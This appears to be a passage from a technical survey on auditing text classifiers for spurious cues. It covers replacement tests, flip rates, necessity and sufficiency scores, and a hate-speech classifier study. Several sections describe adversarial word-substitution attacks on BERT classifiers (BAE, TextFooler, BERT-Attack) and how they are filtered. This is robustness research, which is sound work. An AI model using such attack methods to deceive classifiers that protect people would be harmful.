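The Spielberg example is hypothetical, but the others come from real classifiers. Morris, Lifland and colleagues found the error with "films" in a BERT classifier trained on film reviews (*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, 2020). The review advises readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack, and it is still negative when "film" becomes "films".

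An analyst who looks only for changed predictions will miss the error in the bottom left cell. Suppose the classifier returns "positive" for any text that contains Spielberg's name. Replacing "brilliant" with "dreadful" then doesn't change the prediction, so "brilliant" gets a score near zero. The score is accurate because the classifier doesn't rely on the word, but in this case it should.

Some infilled texts have no clear label. The classifier labelled "Warm, familiar and thoroughly condescending" positive, but the phrase contains both praise and blame, and readers might well disagree about it. In inference data, which have three labels, a changed prediction can be wrong even when the correct label has changed. For example, a replacement may turn a contradiction into a neutral pair, and the classifier may change its prediction from "contradiction" to "entailment".

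### What a flip rate contains

A common summary of a replacement test is the flip rate, the share of infilled texts on which the predicted label changes. It combines two different rates:

flip rate = a · r1 + (1 − a) · r0

Here *a* is the share of infills that change the correct label, *r1* is the flip rate on those infills, and *r0* is the flip rate on the rest. Only *r0* measures flips that are errors. A perfect two-label classifier has *r1* = 1 and *r0* = 0, so its overall flip rate is *a*. If a fifth of the infills change the correct label, its flip rate is 20 percent.

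Very different classifiers can produce the same 20 percent.

| a | r1 | r0 | Behaviour of the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | Makes no errors |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.125 | Misses half the changes of label and flips wrongly on an eighth of the other texts |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.25 | Misses every change of label, and every flip is an error |
| 0 | – | 0.2 | Flips wrongly on a fifth of all texts |

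The analyst cannot recover r0 from the flip rate alone, because the equation has three unknowns. If a is known, r0 must be at least (flip rate − a) / (1 − a) and at most flip rate / (1 − a), since r1 lies between 0 and 1. With a flip rate of 0.2 and a = 0.2, r0 could be anything from 0 to 0.25. With a flip rate of 0.5 and the same a, r0 is at least 0.375, so the classifier must make some errors. The analyst can estimate a by labelling a random sample of the infills, but finding r0 requires knowing which flips occurred on texts whose correct label stayed the same.

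When the replacement score is a difference in probability, it splits in the same way, into a times the average fall in output on infills that change the label plus (1 − a) times the average fall on the others. Suppose a faultless classifier's output drops from 0.95 to 0.05 when the label changes and stays the same otherwise. With a = 0.2, the word scores 0.18. A director's name would get the same score if replacing it with any other name lowered the output by 0.18, although that would be a fault in the classifier. The value of a also varies from word to word, so ranking words by their scores puts many legitimate words near the top.

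### How often infills keep the label

Most of the evidence comes from research on adversarial attacks, programs that change words in a text until a classifier mislabels it. Several attacks take their replacement words from BERT. Their designers want the correct label to stay the same, because otherwise the classifier has made no mistake.

Garg and Ramakrishnan's attack, BAE, starts with the 50 words BERT predicts as most likely to fill a gap. It discards any that are a different part of speech from the original word or that change the sentence too much, as measured by a program that compares sentences. For sentiment tasks it also discards antonyms. Three people judged the sentiment of original and altered reviews from three collections. They gave the expected label to between 90 and 96 percent of the originals and to 84 or 85 percent of the reviews in which BAE had replaced words.

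*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports a much lower figure for the same attack. Its 378 participants read reviews of up to 50 words, some altered by one of nine attacks, and said whether each was positive or negative. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) used a stricter test for four of these attacks. Participants read short fragments before and after a single swap and said whether the meaning was the same.

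| Attack | Source of the replacement words | Altered reviews given the original label | Single swaps judged to keep the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | BERT | 55.4% | 3% |
| BERT-Attack | BERT | 71.1% | 7% |
| PWWS | A dictionary of synonyms | 74.8% | 13% |
| TextFooler | Words with similar numerical representations | 85.9% | 24% |
| None (original reviews) | – | 88.8% | – |

Guessing between two labels would be right 50 percent of the time, so readers of BAE's reviews were barely better than chance at recovering the original label. CLARE, another attack that uses a masked language model, also scored 55.4 percent. *Elephant in the Room* (2020), an earlier evaluation that used crowdsourced judgements, also found that most attacks failed to preserve the label properly.

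It is unclear why the two studies of BAE disagree so much. One possible reason is that Garg and Ramakrishnan used a filter for antonyms, while Hauser and colleagues, who ran BAE from the same software library as Dyrmishi and colleagues, describe only the sentence-similarity filter. If the library's version lets antonyms through, it could replace "good" with "bad", which would explain many of the cases where the correct label changed.

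The last two columns of the table differ because a replacement can change a text's meaning without changing its label. Eisenstein's swap of "pizza" for "movie" would count as a failure in the last column, which is about meaning, and a success in the one before it, which is about labels. The label column is the relevant one for a replacement test.

These percentages don't estimate 1 − a for an ordinary replacement test. An attack keeps only the edits that flip the classifier's prediction, and a good classifier flips mostly when the label has changed. Suppose only 5 percent of infills change the label, and the classifier flips on all of these and on 5 percent of the rest. The flip rate is then 9.75 percent, and just over half of the flips are correct responses to a new label. A result like BAE's could therefore arise even if BERT's infills rarely changed the label. Attacks also try many candidates,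 often change several words and filter the results, so there is no simple way to calculate a from their figures.

The figures are more useful as a warning against counting a classifier's changed prediction on an infilled review as an error every time. A large share of these changed predictions may be correct.

### Choosing words that should not matter

The easiest way to keep the correct label unchanged is to replace only words that don't affect it. Balasubramanian, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *What's in a Name?*, replaced names with others of the same type, such as one person's name with another's or one place name with another. They found that BERT-based models, including ones designed to handle names better, were "surprisingly brittle" on several tasks. If a is close to zero, nearly every flip is an error and the flip rate is approximately r0.

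Even replacing names requires care. In an inference pair, the same person may appear in both the premise and the hypothesis. Changing the name in only one of them can turn an entailment into a neutral pair, so the analyst has to change both. In a review, a name may be part of the opinion, as when a critic compares a film with *Titanic*. The method also works only for words the analyst already knows are irrelevant to the correct label. The analyst can use it to confirm a suspicion that a classifier relies on "Spielberg", but can't apply it to "not", for which a is often large.

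### Asking people to label or write the edits

People can label the infilled texts directly. *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), a collection of altered texts for testing language models, kept an example only if at least four of five annotators gave it the original label. The correct label should therefore have changed in almost none of the surviving texts, but filtering removed an average of 86 percent of the altered SST-2 sentences for each attack, including those discarded because the annotators disagreed.

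Labelling is expensive for a method that needs many infills. Drawing 100 replacements for each word of a 20-word review produces 2,000 texts. Collecting three judgements per text at 15 cents each, the rate paid in 2019 for one study of inference pairs, would cost $900 if every text were different. The total would be somewhat lower because many draws repeat the same word.

Labelling only the flips takes less work. If 200 of the 2,000 texts flip and people find that 90 of those kept their original label, then 4.5 percent of all the infills are errors of this kind. That percentage is (1 − a) · r0, which is close to r0 when a is small. But labelling only the flips misses texts where the label changed and the prediction stayed the same. Finding those requires labelling a sample of the texts that did not flip. Joshi and colleagues labelled small samples of infills for another purpose, to measure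 how often replacing a cue changes the correct label.

People can write the edits instead. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked paid workers to revise film reviews so that the opposite label applied. The revised reviews had to be coherent, with no unnecessary changes. One worker replaced "worst" with "wildest" in "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Kaushik and colleagues read every revised review and rejected about 2 percent, mostly because the sentiment had not changed or the text was spam.

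They did the same for SNLI, where workers revised either the premise or the hypothesis. Three other workers then checked each pair, and the researchers had to discard about 9 percent of the data. The project cost $10,778, including 65 cents for each revision.

Because these edits deliberately change the correct label, they are well suited to finding errors that a flip rate does not show. The table gives the accuracy of classifiers trained on about 1,700 original reviews.

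| Classifier | Original reviews | Revised reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine (a simple model that gives every word a weight) | 80.0% | 51.0% |
| Bidirectional LSTM (a small neural network) | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| BERT | 87.4% | 82.2% |

Every revised review has the opposite label to its original, so the fall in accuracy is a lower bound on how often a classifier was right about the original and then failed to change its prediction. This share was at least 29 percent for the simple model and at least 5 percent for BERT. BERT did much worse on natural language inference. After training on the full SNLI collection, it was right on 90.4 percent of the original pairs but only 54.3 percent of those with a revised premise.

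Human edits don't isolate the effect of a word, however, because a worker may change several at once. Different workers also choose different words. When two people revised the same review, only 19 percent of the words that either replaced were replaced by both. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) adds that workers who rely on simple patterns may change only a few of the features that matter. A classifier could then do well on the revised texts by relying on those few. BERT could also tell revised reviews from originals with 77 percent accuracy, so human authorship doesn't guarantee that a text resembles the classifier's training data.

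### Automatic checks

Programs can also generate edits that are supposed to reverse the label. In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (2020), Wang and Culotta replaced words that seemed to determine a review's sentiment with antonyms and gave the new text the opposite label. For example, replacing "boring" with "interesting" turned "This was a free book that sounded boring to me" into a positive review. Adding such texts to the training data made their classifiers 12 to 25 points more accurate on reviews that people had revised. But the new labels are assumptions. If a review calls a book boring and badly edited, and the program has an antonym only for "boring", the result is a mixed review labeled positive.

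These texts would also be a poor test of the classifier that helped to produce them. To remove bad antonyms, Wang and Culotta kept only those whose weight in their initial classifier had the opposite sign to that of the word replaced. That is reasonable for creating training data, but in a test it would favour replacements to which the classifier already responds correctly.

Attacks usually try to keep the label the same by checking that the altered sentence is similar to the original. One kind of filter converts both sentences into lists of numbers and requires the lists to be close, but it is not very sensitive to a change of one word. The version of BAE that Hauser and colleagues tested required a similarity of at least 0.936 out of 1, yet people judged only 3 percent of its swaps to preserve the meaning. Garg and Ramakrishnan found that inserting words as well as replacing them produced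 higher similarity scores, but people then identified the original sentiment less often.

A stricter filter compares the original word with its replacement, using representations designed to place synonyms close together and antonyms far apart. Morris and colleagues asked people to rate whether altered texts kept their meaning and used the ratings to choose stricter thresholds for both kinds of similarity. They applied these thresholds to TextFooler, which replaces words with similar ones rather than with BERT infills. It had originally turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". With the new thresholds, the average rating on film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes rose from 3.37 to 4.18 out of 5, where 4 meant that people agreed the meaning was the same.

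A second language model can check the label more directly. In a study by Ravuru and Srivastava, Qwen3-32B checked the edits that GPT-4o wrote. If it rejected an edit, GPT-4o tried again with the reasons for the rejection and a record of its earlier attempts. This costs far less than human labelling, but both models may make the same mistakes, so people still need to audit a sample. Repeated attempts also affect which texts end up in the test. Examples tend to be rejected when the cue is hard to remove without changing the label, which leaves only the easier cases in the test.

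### When only synonyms remain

Filtering too strictly creates the opposite problem. Suppose a classifier returns 0.95 for a positive label when a review says "a great film", 0.94 for "excellent", 0.50 for "new" and 0.05 for "terrible". If a masked model gives these three replacements probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the weighted average is 0.54, and "great" scores the difference, 0.41. A filter might reject "terrible" because it reverses the label and "new" because it removes the opinion. With only "excellent" left, the score falls to 0.01, and "great" looks unused even though the classifier depends heavily on it.

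If we keep only replacements that leave the correct label unchanged, we may be unable to measure how much a classifier relies on a word like "great". The word's meaning determines the label, so almost all the remaining replacements are synonyms, and a sensible classifier treats synonyms alike. A small score would only show that the classifier responds consistently to words with the same meaning.

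Strict filters greatly reduce how often these attacks succeed. When Morris and colleagues raised their thresholds, the share of texts on which TextFooler could fool BERT fell from 85–95 percent to 5–15 percent. When Hauser and colleagues required the original word and its replacement to have a similarity of at least 0.5, BAE's success rate on Yelp reviews fell from 31.5 to 0.4 percent. They explain that very few words are likely under BERT, similar to the original word, and able to keep the whole sentence similar. Both groups conclude that BERT classifiers are more robust than earlier work had suggested. That is a fair conclusion about near-synonyms, but the classifiers may still rely on the words that the attacks replaced.

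A filter that requires the same meaning is even less suitable for finding spurious cues. Replacing Spielberg with an unknown director would expose a classifier's reliance on the name, but the filter should reject the swap because it changes what the review says. Preserving the meaning also doesn't always preserve the label. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates modern from early modern English, where changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

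The filter should accept any replacement that leaves the correct label unchanged, however much it changes the meaning. To measure how much a classifier relies on a word such as "great", however, the analyst should keep the replacements that change the correct label and not treat the resulting score as evidence of a fault.

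## Necessary words and sufficient words

The share of replacements that change the correct label, written *a* in the flip-rate formula, measures how much the label depends on a word. In causal theory this is the probability of necessity, and its counterpart is the probability of sufficiency. Judea Pearl defined both for causes in general in 1999, and Tian and Pearl (2013) explain them with medical cases in *Probabilities of Causation*. The probability of necessity is the probability that a patient who was exposed to a hazard and fell ill would have stayed well without the exposure. The probability of sufficiency is the probability that exposure would have made a healthy, unexposed person ill.

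### Definitions for words and correct labels

Joshi and colleagues apply both ideas to texts. Write W for the word in one position, C for the rest of the text, and Y for the correct label. Y(W = w) is the correct label the text would have if someone put the word w in that position. For a word w, a label y and a context c, the two probabilities are

necessity = P( Y(W ≠ w) ≠ y | W = w, C = c, Y = y )

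sufficiency = P( Y(W = w) = y | W ≠ w, C = c, Y ≠ y )

The formulas for necessity and sufficiency relate a word to a label without involving a classifier. Necessity is the probability that, in a text with both the word and the label, replacing the word with a different one that fits changes the label. Sufficiency is the probability that putting the word into a text with neither makes the label appear.

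Both values depend on context, so Joshi and colleagues average them over many texts to describe a word in general. They define a word's spuriousness for a label as one minus its average sufficiency. By this standard, almost every word is spurious to some degree, because some context can always cancel its effect. They accept this, and in practice treat a feature as non-spurious if its sufficiency is high.

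| Feature and label | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "Spielberg", positive review | Low: another name leaves the review positive | Low: adding the name does not rescue a bad review |
| "not", contradiction | High: replacing it often removes the contradiction | Low: many pairs with "not" are not contradictions |
| "the movie is brilliant", positive review | Depends on how much other praise there is | High: adding it makes a neutral review positive |

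Joshi and colleagues call features like "Spielberg" irrelevant and features like "not" necessary.

### The same probabilities for a classifier

To describe a classifier instead, replace the correct label with the predicted one:

- **Necessity for the classifier** is the probability that its prediction changes when another word replaces w, in texts that contain w and for which it predicts y.
- **Sufficiency for the classifier** is the probability that it predicts y once w is in the text, in texts that lacked w and for which it predicted something else.

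Balkır and colleagues took these definitions from *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* (Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi, 2021), which defined them for tables of data such as loan applications. In one of the paper's examples, an applicant who got a loan would have had a 53 percent chance of being refused if his credit history had been worse, which is a necessity score. Another applicant, who was refused, would have had a 28 percent chance of approval if she had wanted the money for furniture, which is a sufficiency score. The method relies on an order among the values, such as worse and better credit histories. Words have no such order, so an analyst working with text has to choose a distribution of replacements.

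A word's necessity for the classifier is its flip rate when the original word is excluded from the replacements. The flip rate doesn't include changes in probability that leave the predicted label the same, which a replacement score would include.

Measuring necessity and sufficiency separately distinguishes redundant words from words that depend on each other, which Shapley values cannot do. If either "superb" or "excellent" is enough for a positive prediction, then in a review containing both, each word is sufficient but has a necessity of 0. If a positive prediction requires both "top" and "notch", each word has a necessity of 1, but neither is sufficient alone.

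An inference classifier has a fault if "not" is excessively sufficient, meaning that the classifier predicts a contradiction almost every time the word appears. High necessity for "not" is not a fault.

The probabilities for a classifier are easier to obtain than those for the correct label. Tian and Pearl prove that frequencies alone generally give only a range for each probability. With a classifier, an analyst can observe the outcomes for both the original text and the changed text, which is why *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* (2024) computes the scores directly. For the correct label, a person has to read and label the changed texts, and Joshi and colleagues list this expense as a limitation of their approach.

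### An estimate from 20 examples

Joshi and colleagues tested necessity this way. They masked the feature in randomly chosen inference examples, had RoBERTa-large fill the gap with any word except the original, and labelled the results themselves. They used 20 examples, but it is unclear whether that was 20 per feature or 20 in total. The intervals below assume 20 per feature.

| Feature | Estimated necessity | 95 percent interval |
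|---|---|---|
| Negation words | 0.8 | 0.56 to 0.94 |
| Words shared by premise and hypothesis | 0.7 | 0.46 to 0.88 |
| Added punctuation ("!!") | 0 | 0 to 0.17 |

This is enough to distinguish punctuation from the other two features, but not to rank negation against shared words. The intervals would be even wider if there were only 20 examples in total. The annotators also knew which result their theory predicted, though few people would dispute that exclamation marks rarely affect whether one sentence follows from another.

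The figure for shared words, 0.7, is harder to interpret. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the doctor". Changing "actor" to "teacher", "paid" to "liked" or "doctor" to "guard" makes the pair neutral, while changing "the" to "an" does not. They conclude that overlap is highly necessary for entailment, because a language model is more likely to propose a word with a different meaning than a synonym. But "A performer gave the physician money" shares almost no words with the premise and still follows from it. The 0.7 therefore seems to measure the necessity of the particular words that RoBERTa replaced, rather than of overlap itself.

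The estimated necessity of negation also depends on how the text is edited. When Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model remove negation while preserving the label, the correct label almost never changed. With those edits, the necessity of negation would be close to 0, compared with 0.8 for RoBERTa's infills.

### Why replacing a word does not test sufficiency

Suppose an analyst replaces "not" with "probably" in a contradictory pair, and the pair stops being a contradiction. To test whether "not" is sufficient in the same sentence, the analyst would have to put it back, which restores the original text. As long as a text's words determine its label, the pair will be a contradiction again. The classifier will also return its original prediction. The test can only be informative if the analyst puts "not" into other sentences.

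Changing the sentence introduces new features. Joshi and colleagues point out that to keep "not" but change the label, some other word must change, such as "good" to "bad". The classifier then has to process how "not" combines with the new word. If it fails, it may be relying too much on "not" or handling the new wording badly. This is one reason two test sets for the same cue can give different results.

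The formal definition also fits "not" less well than the table suggests. Given the premise about two dogs running through a field, "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment, and inserting "not" makes it a contradiction. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral and stays neutral with "not". If half of the other pairs behave like the first example and half like the second, the sufficiency of "not" for contradiction is 0.5, which is not low. The clearest evidence that "not" doesn't guarantee a contradiction is the hypothesis "The pets are sitting on a couch", which is false without "not" and true with it. The formula excludes this case because it considers only texts that don't already have the label.

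One of Joshi and colleagues' synthetic tasks has the same problem. Each input is a sequence of ten numbers. The label is 1 if either the first two numbers match or the sequence contains a 2, but not both. Removing the 2 always reverses the label, so they describe the 2 as a spurious feature with high necessity. But adding a 2 also always reverses the label, so by their formula its sufficiency is 1 and its spuriousness is 0.

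A simpler idea, global sufficiency, avoids this difficulty. In *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023) define a concept as globally sufficient for a label if the label is present whenever the concept is. They tested three classifiers of abusive language on sentences that contain very negative descriptions of a protected group. In 140 sentences the writer was hateful, for example calling the group disgusting, and in another 140 the writer told someone to stop saying such things. A classifier that treats the negative words as sufficient will flag both kinds.

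Their measure of false sufficiency is one minus the classifier's average accuracy over all possible decision thresholds. It was 0.40 for the classifier trained on Jigsaw data, 0.41 for the one trained on Civil Comments, and 0.50 for the one trained on TweetEval. With equal numbers of hateful and harmless sentences, the measure equals 0.5 minus half the difference between the classifier's average outputs for the two kinds. The TweetEval classifier therefore gave both kinds the same average probability, and the other two separated them by only about 0.2. A classifier that labeled every sentence harmless would also score 0.50, so the score has to be checked against the outputs. Here, all three classifiers flagged most sentences of both kinds over a wide range of thresholds.

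### Six hate speech classifiers

The most thorough test of both probabilities is Balkır and colleagues' study of hate speech. In their example, "I hate women", the word "women" should have fairly high necessity, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, but low sufficiency, because merely mentioning women is not hateful.

To generate replacements, they fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters that fills gaps with one to seven tokens. Its training texts were 130,430 harmless posts and comments from Twitter, Reddit, Wikipedia and news sites. The scores for a word come from four steps:

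1. Choose random groups of words in the sentence. The groups include the word for necessity and exclude it for sufficiency.
2. Have the infilling model replace each group, until there are about 100 new texts per word for each score.
3. Run the classifier on the new texts.
4. For necessity, average how far the prediction changed. For sufficiency, average how far it stayed hateful, relative to a baseline.

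The averages are weighted. For necessity, a text with k replaced words has a weight of 1/k, so a text in which only the target word changed counts most. For sufficiency, a text that keeps m original words has a weight of 1/m, so a text that keeps only the target word counts most.

Balkır and colleagues trained two BERT classifiers on each of three datasets, a "hate" version to flag only hate speech and an "abuse" version to flag abusive language in general. They scored the words "women" and "Muslims" in 120 openly hateful sentences from HateCheck, a set of test sentences for such classifiers, leaving out sentences that a classifier had missed. They then ran the classifiers on neutral or friendly sentences about the same groups, such as "I live with two Muslims". The false-positive columns give the share of these sentences that each classifier flagged.

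| Classifier | "Women": necessity | Sufficiency | False positives | "Muslims": necessity | Sufficiency | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta2018-hate | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Founta2018-abuse | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Davidson2017-hate | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Davidson2017-abuse | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
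| Vidgen2021-hate | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Vidgen2021-abuse | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

In the first row, the two words have similar necessity but very different sufficiency, 0.29 for "women" and 0.81 for "Muslims". The classifier wrongly flagged 2 percent of the harmless sentences about women and 78 percent of those about Muslims. HateCheck has 90 such sentences, presumably 45 for each group, which would mean the classifier flagged one sentence about women and 35 about Muslims. Someone who looked only at the necessity scores would have had little warning of this difference.

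For example, in "These women disgust me so much", the word "disgust" had a necessity of 0.96 for Founta2018-hate. When the sentence was about Muslims instead of women, the necessity of "disgust" was only 0.20, and "Muslims" had a sufficiency of 1. The classifier usually still predicted hate when "disgust" was replaced, as long as "Muslims" remained.

Davidson2017-abuse is the exception to the pattern across groups. It has about the same sufficiency for "women" and "Muslims", and slightly more false positives for women. This fits the theory, since its low sufficiency for "Muslims" goes with the lowest false-positive rate for that group. Balkır and colleagues also say that, within each group, higher sufficiency goes with more errors. This is not quite true, because Vidgen2021-hate has higher sufficiency for "women" than Vidgen2021-abuse but fewer false positives.

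Their predictions about necessity were less accurate. They expected lower necessity in the abuse versions, because abuse need not target a protected group. This held in five of six comparisons and failed for "women" in the Davidson data, where necessity rose from 0.58 to 0.82. They also expected classifiers with low necessity to flag abuse of people and things outside protected groups. The classifiers with the lowest and highest necessity fit this prediction. Founta2018-abuse has the lowest necessity for both words, and it flagged 72 percent of the abuse aimed at individuals and 37 percent of the abuse aimed at objects, such as cauliflower. Vidgen2021-hate has the highest, and it flagged no abuse of either kind. Three classifiers between these extremes all have a necessity of 0.82 for "women" but flagged 15, 28 and 61 percent of the abuse aimed at individuals. Flagging abuse of an individual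 is also not a mistake for a classifier trained to detect abuse in general.

### How far to trust these scores

Balkır and colleagues compared their scores with those from LIME and SHAP, a program that estimates Shapley values. SHAP gave the word "Muslims" similar scores for two classifiers, 0.39 for Founta2018-abuse and 0.37 for Davidson2017-abuse, although their false-positive rates were 0.78 and 0.22. The word's sufficiency scores, 0.82 and 0.41, distinguish the two classifiers. LIME gave the word a score of −0.002 for Davidson2017-hate, even though that classifier flagged 78 percent of harmless sentences about Muslims.

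These are the most striking of the twelve combinations of classifier and group. Across all twelve, the published averages correlate with the false-positive rate at 0.95 for sufficiency, 0.76 for SHAP and 0.62 for LIME. Sufficiency is clearly the best predictor, but SHAP is also informative. The comparison favours sufficiency by design, because the sufficiency test keeps "Muslims" and surrounds it with harmless language, producing sentences much like those used to count false positives. The result is still useful, because sufficiency measured on hateful sentences predicted errors on harmless ones.

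The estimator simplifies the definitions. Sufficiency should count only texts that the classifier did not label hateful before the word was added, but the estimator does not check this. If abuse remains elsewhere in the sentence, it may raise the target word's sufficiency score, although filling the gaps with harmless text makes this less common. Necessity has a similar problem. In the sentence about women, "me", "so" and "much" have necessity scores of 0.45 to 0.50, probably in part because they were often replaced along with "women" or "disgust".

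Balkır and colleagues also repeated the calculation with the mask symbol in place of infills, and the general pattern was the same. All twelve necessity scores fell, by between 0.03 and 0.35. The sufficiency scores changed by 0.01 at most. This small change is surprising because the sufficiency texts have many gaps, and it may mean that only the necessity scores were recalculated.

### Infills written for a particular label

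The fall in necessity suggests a side effect of training the generator on harmless text. A mask symbol only removes the word, while a harmless infill, such as "surprises" in "I hate surprises", also adds evidence for the opposite label. Some of the flips may therefore be due to the new words rather than the loss of the old one.

The effect should be stronger when the analyst asks for a label outright, as Mihaila and colleagues did for half of their infills. If Claude is told to reverse the label, the share of predictions that flip depends partly on how well it follows that instruction, so the share does not estimate necessity. Mihaila and colleagues instead fit a simple linear model to 20 infilled versions of each text and report one weight per word, which cannot separate necessity from sufficiency.

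The results also depend on the generator. On film reviews, Mihaila and colleagues' measure of agreement with human highlights was 0.681 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.682 with Gemini 3 Flash, but only 0.578 with GPT-4.1. A model may also refuse to process hate speech. The rival method that paraphrases whole texts produced no valid explanation for 86 percent of the hate speech examples, and Mihaila and colleagues suspect that safety filters were the cause.

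### Estimates from labelled text

Another approach estimates both probabilities from the labels of existing texts, without creating new ones. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Counterfactual Contrastive Learning* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses it to decide which words a sentiment classifier should rely on. The paper starts from the observation that a word's average effect shrinks when similar words are nearby. In Kindle book reviews, a positive word raised the probability of a positive label by 0.547 when the other positive and negative words were equal in number, but by only 0.239 when the other positive words outnumbered the negative ones by three.

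For a word that can only make a review more positive, they prove that

necessity = 1 − P(positive without the word) / P(positive with the word)

sufficiency = 1 − P(negative with the word) / P(negative without the word)

where the rest of the sentence is the same throughout. Identical sentences with and without a word are rare, so a trained model has to predict these probabilities. The formulas also assume that, given the rest of the sentence, nothing else affects both the label and whether the word appears.

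Cheng and colleagues propose using the two probabilities together to remedy shrinking effects. A made-up example for "excellent", with effects close to those in the Kindle data, suggests that only the probability of sufficiency helps.

| | No other praise | Other praise present |
|---|---|---|
| P(positive) with "excellent" | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| P(positive) without it | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| Average effect | 0.55 | 0.24 |
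| Necessity | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Sufficiency | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Necessity falls along with the average effect, because a review full of praise would still be positive without any one word of it. Sufficiency stays the same because it is measured only on reviews that would otherwise be negative.

Cheng and colleagues rank words by a combination of the two scores, treat the top fifth or so as causes of the label, and train the classifier to rely only on those. They trained on one collection of reviews and tested on another, using three kinds of language model. The gain in accuracy over ordinary training was modest but consistent, averaging 2.0 points, and the method was the best of the six they compared in 14 of 18 cases. These results evaluate the training method, and are only indirect evidence about whether the necessity and sufficiency estimates are right.

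The weak point is the assumption that a word always pushes the label in one direction, which Tian and Pearl call monotonicity. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that "not", "never" and "hardly" violate it. Eisenstein's four balanced reviews show how large the resulting error can be. Suppose a model gives the two positive reviews, "was delicious" and "wasn't disappointing", a 0.95 probability of being positive, and the two negative ones 0.05. Removing the negation from "wasn't disappointing" makes the review negative, so the true necessity is 1. The formula gives 0.95 for sentences with "disappointing" but 1 − 0.95/0.05 = −18 for those with "delicious", and the average is about −8.5. A method that ranks words by these scores would put negation at the bottom and treat it as spurious. Without the assumption, the frequencies in this example are consistent with any necessity from 0 to 1.

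Researchers have also applied the two probabilities to a classifier's internal features. Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective*, switch off single features in the last layer and retrain that layer to favour features that are both necessary and sufficient. They use a lower bound on the joint probability, but the printed formula subtracts the probability of a different label, whereas Tian and Pearl subtract that of the same label. The printed formula can exceed the joint probability, so it is probably a misprint. Because the scores are for internal features, an auditor cannot use them to find which words the classifier relies on.

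*Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) applies the definitions to the written reasoning of language models. To test whether a step is necessary, the method replaces it, has the model rewrite the later steps, and checks whether the answer changes. The later steps can adapt to the replacement, whereas a word replacement test holds the rest of the text fixed. A step may therefore count as unnecessary because the model reaches the same answer another way, even if the original answer depended on that step.

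## Testing classifiers for spurious cues

To test whether a classifier has learned a spurious cue, an analyst replaces the cue in many texts and compares the average change in output with the change that other edits cause. One large replacement score is not enough evidence, because the effect may be specific to that text.

### The steps of a test

1. Write the cue as a rule that a program can check, such as "the review contains the word 'Spielberg'".
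2. Collect texts that match the rule, preferably ones that the classifier did not train on.
3. Replace the cue in each text, either with infills from a masked language model or by having a larger model rewrite the text.
4. Check every new text. A program confirms that the cue is gone. A person or a second language model judges whether the text reads naturally and decides its correct label, without seeing the original label.
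5. Run the classifier on both versions and calculate shift = f(edited text) − f(original text), where f is the probability of the label that goes with the cue. A negative shift means that the probability fell when the cue was removed.
6. Average the shifts and test whether the average differs from zero by more than chance would explain.
7. Replace control words in the same texts and compare the two averages.

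For step 6, the usual choice is a paired t-test, which calculates

t = average shift / (s / √n)

where s is the standard deviation of the shifts and n is the number of original texts. If a text has several infilled versions, the analyst averages them first, so that each text counts once. With a hundred or more texts, t falls outside the range from −2 to 2 about one time in 20 when the cue has no effect. An analyst who tests 20 harmless cues should therefore expect about one false alarm, and needs a stricter threshold.

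Comparing a cue with control words can change the conclusion. If replacing "Spielberg" in 200 reviews lowers the probability of a positive label by an average of 0.06, with a standard deviation of 0.20, then t is −4.2, which is strong evidence of a shift. If replacing an ordinary noun in the same reviews lowers the probability by 0.04, only 0.02 of the fall is specific to "Spielberg". The t value for that difference is only −1.4 if the differences between the two shifts also have a standard deviation of 0.20. The control words should resemble the cue in grammar and frequency. They should also be about as easy for the masked model to guess, since predictable words get low scores however much the classifier relies on them.

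How to read the result depends on whether the cue affects the correct label.

| Edit | A good classifier | A sign of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Replace an irrelevant cue: "Spielberg" becomes another name | Gives about the same output | The output shifts more than it does for control words |
| Replace a necessary cue so that the label changes: "not" becomes "probably" | Changes its prediction to the new label | The prediction stays the same |
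| Reword the text to remove a necessary cue but keep the label | Gives about the same output | The probability of the label falls |
| Keep a necessary cue and change other words so that the label changes | Changes its prediction to the new label | The prediction stays the same |

Replacing "not" with another single word often changes the correct label, so this edit cannot show that a classifier relies too much on "not". Showing overreliance requires one of the last two edits in the table.

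### Ten cues in inference data

Ravuru and Srivastava automated most of this procedure. GPT-4o read 5,000 MultiNLI training pairs in batches, without their labels, and wrote surface patterns as short Python expressions. Filtering out faulty and duplicate expressions reduced 625 patterns to 172. The researchers then kept patterns that correlated with a label in one part of the data and also in a held-out part, and selected the ten that scored best on strength, coverage and precision.

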